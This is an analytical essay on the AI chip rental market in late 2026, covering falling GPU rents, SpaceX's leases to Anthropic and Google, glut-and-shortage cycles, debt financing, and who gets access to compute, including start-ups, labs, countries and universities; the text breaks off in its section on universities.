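Until November, SpaceX was asking $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, about a third more than Google's rate. Chip owners have several reasons to give large customers a discount. One contract can fill a whole building, while renting the same chips to small companies takes dozens of negotiations and leaves some chips idle between contracts. If small clusters were idle a quarter of the time, an owner charging $15 would earn an average of $11.25 an hour, slightly less than Google pays. A large customer with good credit also makes it easier for the owner to borrow.

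Small customers had little bargaining power. The large labs and cloud companies had taken almost all new chips on long contracts, so anyone who needed a few hundred at short notice had to pay what the remaining sellers asked.

### The price cuts of November

In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients about "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", as Parekh recounts. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to between $10 and $12 an hour. Several other prices had fallen too:

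| Price | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, small Blackwell clusters | Its earlier price of $15–15.50 | Down 20–35% |
| B300, Ornn, 24 November | Peak in mid-October | Down 24% |
| H200, Ornn, 24 November | Peak in early November | Down 16% |
| B200, Ornn, 24 November | Peak in early November | Down 9% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis, November | October | Down 10% |

The last of these was the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts SemiAnalysis tracks, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

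SpaceX seems to have lowered its price to follow the market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. If that figure is comparable with Ornn's, the B300 cost $14 to $15 an hour at its October peak, about what SpaceX had been charging. SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 is close to the November market rate.

Anthropic also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% less than Ornn's price of $6.53. The comparison is slightly unfair because Ornn's price is for immediate rental, so the discount may mainly reflect what SpaceX expects an H200 to be worth by early 2027.

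Even at $5, SpaceX might earn more from these chips than before. If Anthropic pays about $2.30 for its older chips, as calculated above, a new tenant would pay about twice as much. 自由時報 cautions that SemiAnalysis hasn't published its report, that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed the news, and that Anthropic's reason is unclear.

### Weaker demand or new supply

Investors feared that demand was weakening. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6% on the day of the SemiAnalysis report, and CoreWeave's and Nebius's each fell 11%. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some AI start-ups had rented too many servers.

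Start-ups with spare chips are stronger evidence of weak demand than Anthropic's decision to return H200s, because Anthropic had a good reason to return them even if its own demand was growing. In the benchmark that Wccftech reported, an H200 could run 1.4 agents at once and a GB300 could run 57.5. At $5 an hour for an H200 and about $11 for a GB300, running one agent for an hour costs $3.57 on the H200 and about 19 cents on the GB300. The gap is much smaller for models that fit easily on an H200, but a lab that serves large models to agents would gladly replace its H200s as soon as it could get enough new chips. Anthropic had also said it planned to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts.

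Sublet listings alone don't show why tenants are subletting their chips. In the spring, tenants sublet because rents had risen enough for them to make a profit. By December, brokers said tenants were subletting because they had too many chips.

SemiAnalysis argues that demand did not weaken. According to 凤凰网's report of its analysis, few leases of under three years were signed for most of 2026 because five-year contracts had taken nearly all new chips, and those few deals gave a distorted picture. Then three new sources of supply appeared. Nvidia is working with several smaller cloud companies to open more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases without waiting for customers to sign up. A new US export rule has also left about 300 megawatts in need of new tenants.

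At 480 chips per megawatt, the first and last of these alone could hold about 430,000 GB300s. Their combined capacity is under 5% of the roughly 20 gigawatts that the United States was expected to add in 2026. Such a small share could still move prices by a quarter if few other chips are available on short leases.

Suppose a market has 100 chips, 90 of them on long contracts. Customers want 15 chips on short leases at the old price, but only 10 are available. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the short-term rent rises to 1.5 times its old level. If three more chips become available, the rent falls to 15 / 13, or 1.15 times the old level. That is a drop of 23%, almost as much as the B300's, although total supply grew only 3% and demand didn't change.

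Most of the new capacity will open in 2027, but it can affect prices sooner. Buyers could already reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for February, and a company that can wait until then has little reason to pay a high price in November.

The pattern across chips also fits the supply explanation. The B300's price fell most, and much of the new capacity uses chips of that generation. The H200 had the next-largest fall, just as 50,000 of them were returning to the market. The B200, which had no comparable new source of supply, fell least and soon recovered part of the loss, rising 4.7% to $9.52 in the week to 28 November. The H100 and H200 also rose that week, while the B300 fell further. A general drop in demand would more likely have lowered all four prices together.

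So new supply better explains the fall in short-term rents in November, though this explanation relies largely on claims by a firm that helps arrange rentals. In June, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and by October it had raised its 2027 forecast to 26.4 million. If a few hundred thousand extra chips can lower short-term rents this much, demand will have to grow quickly in 2027 to keep them from falling again.

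### Musk's two markets

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on 28 November that small deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) adds that the average rent SpaceX receives was rising.

The two could diverge because training depends more than inference on a fast network across the cluster. Training a large model on tens of thousands of chips requires them to exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves expensive processors idle. Few providers can offer a cluster of that size with a fast enough network. For inference, a model such as Kimi K2.6 fits in a single rack of 72 chips, and an operator can serve more users by adding racks that barely need to communicate. A cluster of 5,000 chips is about 70 such racks.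 If Musk is right, the chips that are getting cheaper include many that work well for inference, and the shortage is worst for training.

But a higher average rent wouldn't prove this. Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* reports that Google started paying its full monthly fee only in October, after a reduced rate while SpaceX brought the chips into service. SpaceX would average $5.27 per chip-hour with Anthropic as its only large tenant, and adding Google's 110,000 chips at $11.46 raises the average to $6.83. That is a 30% increase without a higher price for anyone, and the average would rise again if 50,000 cheap H200s dropped out of the total.

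Musk also has an interest on both sides of the market. The Google and Anthropic leases could bring SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than its 2025 revenue, so it gains if customers believe that large clusters are becoming more valuable. SpaceX also wants to rent GB300s to run its own model, Grok, which would free the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. As a tenant, it gains if owners of ordinary inference capacity believe that prices are falling.

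The request does support part of Musk's account, because he would consider only GB300s that were already installed and switched on. A company building up to 3 gigawatts of its own capacity would be unlikely to look for chips elsewhere if it had enough for that winter. Capacity could therefore be scarce in December and much easier to find by spring.

No public index tracks rents for the largest clusters, because landlords and tenants negotiate them privately. Anthropic's leases with SpaceX may soon provide some evidence. Anthropic's November prospectus shows that the initial periods of some of these contracts end in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX could threaten to give 90 days' notice to get a higher rent if large clusters are becoming more valuable, and Anthropic could do the same to get a lower one if they are not.

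## How a shortage can turn into a glut

High rents make new chips look like an excellent investment. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. A B200 rented continuously at $8.92 an hour, Ornn's price in early December, earns about $59,000 in that time. At $3.20 an hour, roughly what Nscale's long contracts would bring in for a GB300, earning the same amount takes just over two years. The quick payback therefore depends on short-term rents staying high, which becomes less likely as more companies order chips in response.

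### The investment cycle

The cycle starts when buyers can't get enough capacity. Start-ups that used to rent all the chips they needed to serve customers have had trouble finding them, and some now buy their own, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Cloud companies and labs also order more, and none of them can see how much the others have ordered. The capacity arrives one year later if it needs only a new building, and several years later if it needs a new memory factory. Because buyers have already paid deposits and suppliers have already expanded, most of it arrives even if demand hasn't kept up.

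Suppose 100 units of compute exactly meet demand in year 0. Everyone expects demand at the current rent to grow 2.5-fold a year, chips take two years to arrive, and nobody can cancel an order. Buyers have therefore ordered enough to bring capacity to 250 in year 1 and 625 in year 2. But demand grows only 1.5-fold in year 1, then returns to 2.5-fold. When rents fall in year 1, buyers stop ordering, so no new chips arrive in year 3. The last column shows the rent that would match demand to capacity if the price elasticity of demand is 1:

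| Year | Expected demand | Actual demand at the old rent | Capacity | Rent (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 250 | 150 | 250 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 625 | 375 | 625 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 938 | 625 | 1.5 |

One slow year causes two years of low rents, because in year 2 capacity grows as fast as demand and the gap between them stays the same. If the rent starts at $12 million a year per megawatt, within the range most labs pay, it falls to $7.2 million. That is less than the $8.5 million a year Epoch AI estimates it costs to build and run a data centre, but eight times the cost of running one that already exists. Owners would keep their existing chips running but order no more, which leads to the shortage in year 3.

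Real buyers wouldn't all stop ordering at once, so the swing would probably be smaller. It would be larger if demand responded less to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rent would fall by 64% and then rise to 2.25 times its original level. If chip suppliers are cautious and each company in the chain orders a little less than its customers ask for, as Dylan Patel describes, the shortage lasts longer but leaves fewer surplus chips afterwards.

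### Work for hundreds of millions of agents

Nobody can observe demand in 2027, but forecasters can estimate how much capacity is on its way. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many GB300-equivalents that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each one can run:

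agents = GB300-equivalents × agents per GB300-equivalent

In the figure of 30 to 170 million frontier agents, an agent is one continuously running session of a model like the one behind Claude Code. Each agent works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so together they could match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

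Stewart estimates 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek agents could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, roughly the world's population.

Li and Bye then compare this capacity with revenue. If 20% of the compute earned money at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. At current prices, 4–8% of the compute could earn that $1 trillion.

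The top of the revenue range is twice the bottom, as in the range for Fable 5 agents, so the revenue range probably refers to that model. If so, a fifth of the compute would run 6 to 12 million agents, and each would have to earn about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour around the clock. At that rate, the hours a full-time employee works in a year would cost customers roughly $105,000. That is believable for an agent that can do a skilled engineer's job, but customers would have to find millions of such jobs within about a year. An earlier Epoch AI article, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, also says that agents' effect on the economy depends on how fully they can replace human workers, as well as on how many agents there are.

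One reader objected to assuming that prices would stay at current levels. If the price of a given ability keeps falling by 47% a quarter, it will drop by 96% in the five quarters to the end of 2027. If the whole fall came from thinner margins, the same agents would bring in only about $110–220 billion. If it came from efficiency, the chips could still bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion, but only if they ran about 24 times as many agents and there was enough work for all of them.

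The $1 trillion is also uncertain. Between the end of July and the end of October, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of 2.4 times a year. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at that rate from August's $105 billion, it would reach only about $360 billion by the end of 2027. On the other hand, the comparison sets the revenue of a few developers against memory for all the world's AI chips. Companies such as Google and Meta use many of those chips for search, advertising and other products that earn money without selling tokens.

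Li and Bye present the gap as a question about demand rather than a forecast of a glut. They warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips. Some of the capacity could go into research, which keeps chips in use but brings in no money until a better model goes on sale. The owners could then have trouble repaying their loans even though few chips were idle.

### How long contracts hide spare capacity

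Take-or-pay contracts can hide a fall in demand for months or years. Suppose a start-up has rented 1,000 chips for three years at $4 an hour each and now needs only 700. It still owes $1,200 an hour for the other 300. The cloud company earns the same revenue and counts every chip as rented, so it has no reason to cut its orders for new ones.

The start-up can reduce its loss by subletting. If it rents out the 300 spare chips at $3 an hour each, it brings in $900 an hour and cuts its loss from $1,200 an hour to $300. Even a rent of $1 an hour would help, because the start-up has to pay for the chips either way. A cloud company deciding whether to buy new chips can't accept a rent that low, so sublet chips can undercut new ones. Overcapacity may therefore appear first among companies that lease chips, rather than among the cloud companies that own them.

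A shortage seems to have turned into a glut in late 2026, though its scale is hard to measure. The Information treated November's unsold servers as a test of the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips has no limit. In December, brokers told The Information that some start-ups were acting quietly, which obscures how much capacity is spare. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) recounts the brokers' claim that one well-known start-up was reselling compute even though its main AI business earned tens of millions of dollars a month. They also said that other companies were hurrying to sell off their stocks of chips and that prices for multi-year leases had fallen considerably.

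The most important of these claims is that multi-year prices have fallen, because the price of a long lease reflects what providers and customers expect rents to be later. A cheaper three-year lease suggests that customers no longer fear being without capacity in 2028 or 2029, or that providers fear having idle servers.

Subletting can also happen without a fall in demand. One broker expected developers to rent out their clusters whenever they were not training a model. If a lab trains for eight months of the year and sublets for the other four, its cluster is in use for 50% longer than if it sat idle between training runs. This adds supply without adding chips, but it is a one-time increase for each cluster. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google are a much larger case. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, attributes them partly to a real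 shortage at Anthropic, which badly needed the chips that SpaceX's AI company, xAI, could spare.

Published rents support the view that most spare chips are still put to use. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reports that the B200 price on Ornn's index rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis' figure rose from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's head of markets had seen only a small, one-time drop when the new US export rule took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research had found no sign that demand had changed.

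However, a three-month comparison leaves out the fall from November's peak. The $8.92 is also about 6% below the price EconoTimes gave for 28 November, if the two figures are comparable. McKay adds that the data come largely from neoclouds, which are much smaller than hyperscalers, so surplus capacity inside a hyperscaler would barely affect these indices.

Estimates of how much capacity the export rule freed also differ. SemiAnalysis counted about 300 megawatts. The head of the neocloud General Compute told reporters it might be a gigawatt, but thought even that was too little to cause an extreme glut. A gigawatt is about 5% of the server capacity the United States was expected to add in 2026.

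Changes in demand affect suppliers much faster under some contracts. Parekh notes that the 90-day notice clauses in SpaceX's main leases give the company a reason to cut prices early and find new tenants before the chips become idle. McKay reports that proposed political limits on data-centre construction might also let labs escape part of their long-term commitments, although the same limits would reduce supply.

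### How credit makes the swings larger

Borrowing lets companies order more chips when rents are high and forces them to cut back more sharply when lenders lose confidence. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of $489 billion in AI-related bonds and loans in the first nine months of 2026, up from $322 billion in all of 2025. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that the Bank of England expects large technology companies alone to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion.

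Off-balance-sheet commitments include promises to lease a separate company's data centre or guarantee the loans on it. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar, the Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

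Nvidia's guarantees are an example of circular financing. In August it announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. If AI revenue disappointed, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover its customers' debts at the same time. CFi.CN puts Nvidia's guarantees at up to $118 billion, and The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a higher total for the company's support. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way. It therefore can't rescue a project that fails to find a lender.

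Lenders became more cautious in the autumn. Rike and Buchanan cite *Financial Times* figures showing that global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few huge deals can distort a single month, but the price of credit also rose for weaker borrowers. Most of CoreWeave's existing debt costs about 7% a year, because customers with strong credit ratings have signed contracts for the chips. Investors wanted 15–16% to buy its ordinary bonds, which don't have that protection. In October, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a chance of default above 60% within five years.

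The higher interest rate substantially raises the rent a new cluster must earn. A $1 billion loan repaid in five equal yearly instalments costs $244 million a year at 7% and $298 million at 15%, or 22% more. Lenders can also finance a smaller share of the price. A company with $1 billion of its own can buy a $5 billion cluster if lenders advance 80% of the cost, but only a $2.5 billion cluster if they advance 60%.

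Expensive credit raises rents by reducing competition, not by letting existing providers charge more for the same chips, since their customers can go to a rival with cheaper loans. A start-up that can't borrow to buy chips has to keep renting them, and a customer that was waiting for a neocloud's next data center has to bid for capacity in an existing one. Rents can therefore rise within months of a credit squeeze, although the missing chip orders don't reduce supply until a year or more later. If many chips are already idle, rents can fall at first, because a provider short of cash may accept almost any rent to meet its next loan payment.

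CoreWeave's newest loan shows how a fall in chip rents could hurt lenders. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years and is backed by customer contracts averaging about three. If CoreWeave repaid it in equal yearly instalments at 7%, about 44% of the loan would remain when the average contract ended. The company would then have to find new customers at the market rent. It would profit if chips were still scarce, but a glut could leave it unable to repay the rest of the loan.

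*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that chips lose value faster than their owners repay the loans against them, citing the 57% fall in SemiAnalysis' H100 composite index between late 2023 and October 2025. But rents then recovered while newer chips were scarce, so a lender who had seized H100s in October 2025 could have rented them out for over a third more by the following spring.

Feeley also quotes Elon Musk's claim that debt markets had almost completely closed to companies without large revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. Musk said SpaceX had still borrowed $40 billion for chips. SpaceX would benefit if tenants thought its rivals were about to fail, but large technology companies do have more ways to raise money. Rike and Buchanan report that Meta planned to issue $95 billion in new shares. A credit squeeze might therefore move orders from neoclouds to richer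 companies, reducing the number of chips available to outside tenants more than the total number built.

A default wouldn't remove working chips from the market either. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that gives lenders the right to take over its Colossus cluster and rent out the 200,000 chips until they recover their money. A lender or a new owner who paid little for the chips could charge less than the original owner did. But a cluster needs skilled engineers to keep it running. About 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, so if the engineers left and nobody repaired the failures, about a sixth of the chips would be out of service after two years.

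### The fibre glut of 2001

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, encouraged the belief that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. By 2001 only a few per cent of the fibre carried any data, and the price of bandwidth was collapsing. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

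AI has some of the same weaknesses as the telecom boom. Companies are again borrowing to build for several years of very fast growth, and many rely on similar forecasts. Nvidia now guarantees its customers' loans, much as the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to their own customers. New equipment also made the telecom glut worse by sending many colours of light down one strand of fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Better serving software could likewise contribute to a glut by getting more tokens from installed chips, if customers didn't find uses for the extra tokens.

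The comparison with fibre fails because much more of the AI capacity is in use. Digging the trench was a large part of the cost of a fibre route, so companies laid many more strands than they needed at little extra expense. A spare AI chip costs as much as one in use and takes up scarce power, so companies have much less reason to install chips in advance. Most chips are in use as soon as they start working, and tenants with too many in late 2026 were still finding others to take them.

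A surplus of AI chips could also disappear sooner than a surplus of fibre. If 5% of a fibre network is in use and traffic doubles every year, filling it takes more than four years. If 80% of AI chips are in use and demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the rest are in use within about three months, provided no new chips arrive. An AI glut would therefore last only if demand almost stopped growing or if supply grew faster than demand for several years. Supply could grow that fast, since the total compute in AI chips has recently grown 2.6-fold a year.

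Chips age quickly, which makes a glut of them more damaging to investors than a glut of fibre. Fibre that nobody used in 2001 could still carry video a decade later, so its new owners could wait for demand to grow. An idle H100 loses value with each new generation of chips and may never earn back its purchase price. Data-centre buildings and power connections last much longer. Feeley expects companies with strong credit to buy these sites at a discount from failed neoclouds. The buyers could then install new chips without waiting years for a grid connection.

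## Who gets capacity and who goes without

A customer can lack access to AI because nobody has capacity to sell, because the capacity on sale costs too much, or because the only models on offer are weaker ones. More money solves the problem of price. It does little for a customer whose suppliers have sold out, and it buys a better model only if the developer sells that model to outsiders. The main forecasts imply different mixtures of the three:

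| Forecast | No capacity at any price | Capacity costs too much | Weaker models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shortage | Common while chips are tied up in long contracts | Widespread | Common, as customers economise |
| Glut | Rare | Rare | Where a lab or a government withholds the best models |
| Split market | Mainly for large clusters | Mainly for the best models | The usual case |

Epoch AI forecasts a compute crunch and Dylan Patel forecasts concentration, but neither gives a probability that any group will go without capacity. Epoch AI says only that a crunch is "likely near". Patel comes closest on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he jokes that Anthropic owns everything in all but one of 80,000 possible worlds. A usable probability would have to specify the customer, the model, the price and the date, because a hospital that can't get Claude Fable 5.2 at ten in the morning may have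 no trouble getting Kimi K2.6.

### How sellers ration capacity

Companies that own AI compute meet their own needs first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent out a good deal of it but decide how much. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves its own Gemini customers as well as outside customers who rent compute.

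Tenants with good credit come next, because a neocloud that signs a five-year contract with Meta or Microsoft can borrow cheaply against it. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, raising a neocloud's cost of funds from 5.62% to 10%, roughly what it would pay without such a contract, cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. To restore that margin, a tenant with weak credit would have to pay about 11% more rent, before any charge for the risk of empty racks.

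Companies that sell finished models ration in less visible ways. In March 2026 Anthropic's status page showed 98.92% uptime for its chatbot over 30 days, with nearly eight hours of disruption. Alderson says the company tried to free up compute by lowering the default effort setting on its Opus 4.6 model to medium, temporarily removing three older models from Claude Code and switching off suggested prompts, so subscribers got slightly less for the same fee. Alderson concedes that a sudden influx of users leaving ChatGPT might explain the episode, but found poor reliability across the industry. Alibaba's cloud was serving its flagship open-weight model at 6 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens took almost three minutes.

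Anthropic also lowered its quotas at busy times. Suppose a provider can serve 100 requests a second, and customers want 130 during the twelve busiest hours and 70 during the other twelve. Total demand equals total capacity, but the provider must turn away 23% of requests during the busy hours. A peak-hour limit that moves 30 requests a second to the quieter hours lets the provider serve everyone without adding chips. This only works for jobs that can wait, and it doesn't help once demand exceeds capacity around the clock.

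Anthropic was short of compute more than money. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand. It contrasted Anthropic's disciplined spending with OpenAI's "ferocious" purchases of compute. That discipline had pleased investors, but it left Anthropic with less capacity when demand jumped. Parekh recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company could grow 80-fold in a year. That month, Anthropic turned to SpaceX for chips.

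Some customers can pay to be served first. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-5.6. Faster responses use more chip time per token, so a priority tier changes the order in which customers are served and also leaves less capacity for everyone else.

### Start-ups and new labs

For most of 2026, young AI companies had trouble renting chips even when they had cash, because customers with five-year contracts had taken nearly all the new ones.

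A venture-backed start-up usually wants a large cluster for a short time, so it can produce results and raise more money. Nishball and colleagues found such companies paying more upfront and signing for longer than they wanted, renting fewer chips or the wrong type, and accepting start dates far in the future. Inference providers were in a worse position because they can't predict their customers' traffic, so they refuse to sign for more than a year and would rather go without.

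Prepayment can exclude a company that could afford to pay monthly. At $6.75 an hour each, 1,000 GB300s cost about $4.9 million a month. A start-up with $60 million in the bank could pay that for a year from its cash and growing revenue. If the neocloud requires the full year in advance, the start-up owes $59 million on the first day and has only about $1 million left for salaries and other expenses.

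Large labs made this worse by entering the market for shorter leases. SemiAnalysis noted in April that the large labs were renewing their old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from reaching smaller tenants. By December the pressure had eased, and new labs could bargain over clusters for early 2027, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported by 凤凰网. New labs were shut out for perhaps a year, which is a long time for a company that has to show progress before its money runs out.

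### How much compute the frontier labs use

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate from May. The table combines that work with the more detailed figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and the Epoch AI article that accompanied them:

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents |
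|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1–2.5 |
| Anthropic | Probably 1.1–1.3 |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI |

The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are rough because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide chips between their labs and their other businesses. Much of the remaining compute goes to recommending videos and choosing advertisements. Some goes to running open-weight models, to smaller developers, and to work in fields such as biology and robotics.

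The world's total compute tripled in 2025, but the two leaders grew faster, OpenAI about 4.5-fold and Anthropic nearly sixfold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

Whether a lab's spending on compute grows threefold or fourfold a year greatly affects how quickly its share of the world's total grows. If the price of compute stays constant and the total grows 2.7-fold a year, a lab with fourfold growth doubles its share in less than two years, while a lab with threefold growth needs more than six. Rising rents would slow both, because each dollar would buy less compute.

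### Could two labs end up with most of it?

Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, with the two labs taking about 30% of the 2026 additions and 40–50% of those in 2027. New chips do far more work per watt than old ones, so he argues that a large share of recent additions amounts to an even larger share of total compute.

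That last step is weaker than it seems, because everyone else is buying new chips too. The labs' share of all compute can't exceed their highest share of the compute added in any one year. The table assumes that each year's chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. The figure of 50 gigawatts for older capacity is based on Dwarkesh Patel's total of just over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

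| Installed | Gigawatts | Compute per gigawatt (2026 = 1) | The two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 50 | 0.67 | 8% |
| 2026 | 30 | 1 | 30% |
| 2027 | 50 | 1.5 | 45% |
| 2028 | 70 | 2.25 | Unknown |

If the labs took half of the 2028 additions, they would finish the year with 42% of the world's compute. They would need about 65% of the additions to reach half of the world's compute, and 75% would bring them to 55%. If work per watt doubled every year instead, they would still need 58% of the additions to reach half. Patel's forecast therefore depends on large purchases that the labs haven't contracted yet and that, by his own account, would require much higher rents.

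Other buyers would compete with the labs for chips. Google, Meta and Amazon may prefer to keep theirs. At current rents, Patel says, almost anyone can make money by putting Kimi's published weights on a GB300 rack and selling the tokens, so the labs have to outbid many small competitors. They can do that only while their models earn much more per chip. In August they were holding back their strongest models for safety reasons, which reduced that advantage. Anthropic's slower growth in the autumn also suggests that the advantage had shrunk.

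Finance is another limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have little capacity left to take from other users, sustaining fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI speeds up the whole economy.

Concentration could leave outsiders short of capacity even if they offered to pay more. Patel suggests that Jane Street may earn $200 million a year from a megawatt of inference and pay Anthropic $100 million for it. If Anthropic expects the same megawatt to be worth several hundred million dollars in its own research, it has no reason to sell. Patel is somewhat reassured that customers currently keep most of the value that models create. Dwarkesh objects that this reassurance no longer holds if labs move their compute into research because it pays better there. He also worries about the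 political consequences of two companies holding a growing share of the world's capacity to do work.

### Countries with few chips

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The other 18% has gone to countries with nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Per head, the United States has received roughly 75 times as much as those countries and 30 times as much as China.

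Where the chips are located matters less than these ratios suggest, as long as data can cross borders. A company in Nairobi can send a request to a model in Ohio and get an answer within seconds. Location becomes important when a government decides who may use the chips, or when a provider short of capacity must choose between domestic and foreign customers.

Chinese labs already face the first problem. US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The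 US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The law excludes Chinese labs, so a data centre would still need a licence even if one offered double the market rent. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule freed about 300 megawatts. That is small compared with American plans, but it equals the total capacity of two or three leading Chinese labs, which Patel says have 100–200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance.

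Chinese labs have achieved a lot with little compute, though. Anthropic should have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much as a typical leading Chinese lab, yet it is only months ahead in capability. One reason is that most of a frontier lab's compute goes to experiments. Patel estimates that the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months.

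China may also replace some of what it has lost. Patel expects its factories to supply 5–10 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028. He thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, including some foreign chips, but that the total might match only 20 gigawatts of American hardware because the domestic chips would be much weaker. The forecast depends on whether the United States also restricts the machines that Chinese factories need.

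The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a licence while an American rival builds nearby. Parekh points out that American labs could get the capacity that Chinese tenants give up.

Higher interest rates could also limit poorer countries' access to compute. Dwarkesh argues that trillions of dollars of borrowing for data centres will raise rates for everyone, and that countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria are exposed because they have heavy debts and low tax revenue. Their governments would have less to spend on compute just as it became more expensive. This is speculative, since nobody knows how much AI borrowing will move world interest rates. Dylan Patel guesses that Meta might pay 8% instead of 5–6%, but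 says the number is based on intuition.

### Universities, safety researchers and public bodies

Academic groups rent the same small clusters as start-ups, but they usually have a fixed grant and no investors. An experiment that uses 64 H100s for three months takes about 140,000 chip-hours. At the one-year contract rate, this would have cost $238,000 in October 2025 and $329,000 in March 2026. The same hours on H200s would have cost $1.1 million at Ornn's short-term price in early November. In the spring, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no cluster of that size, so a research group with the grant money could still have found nothing to rent.

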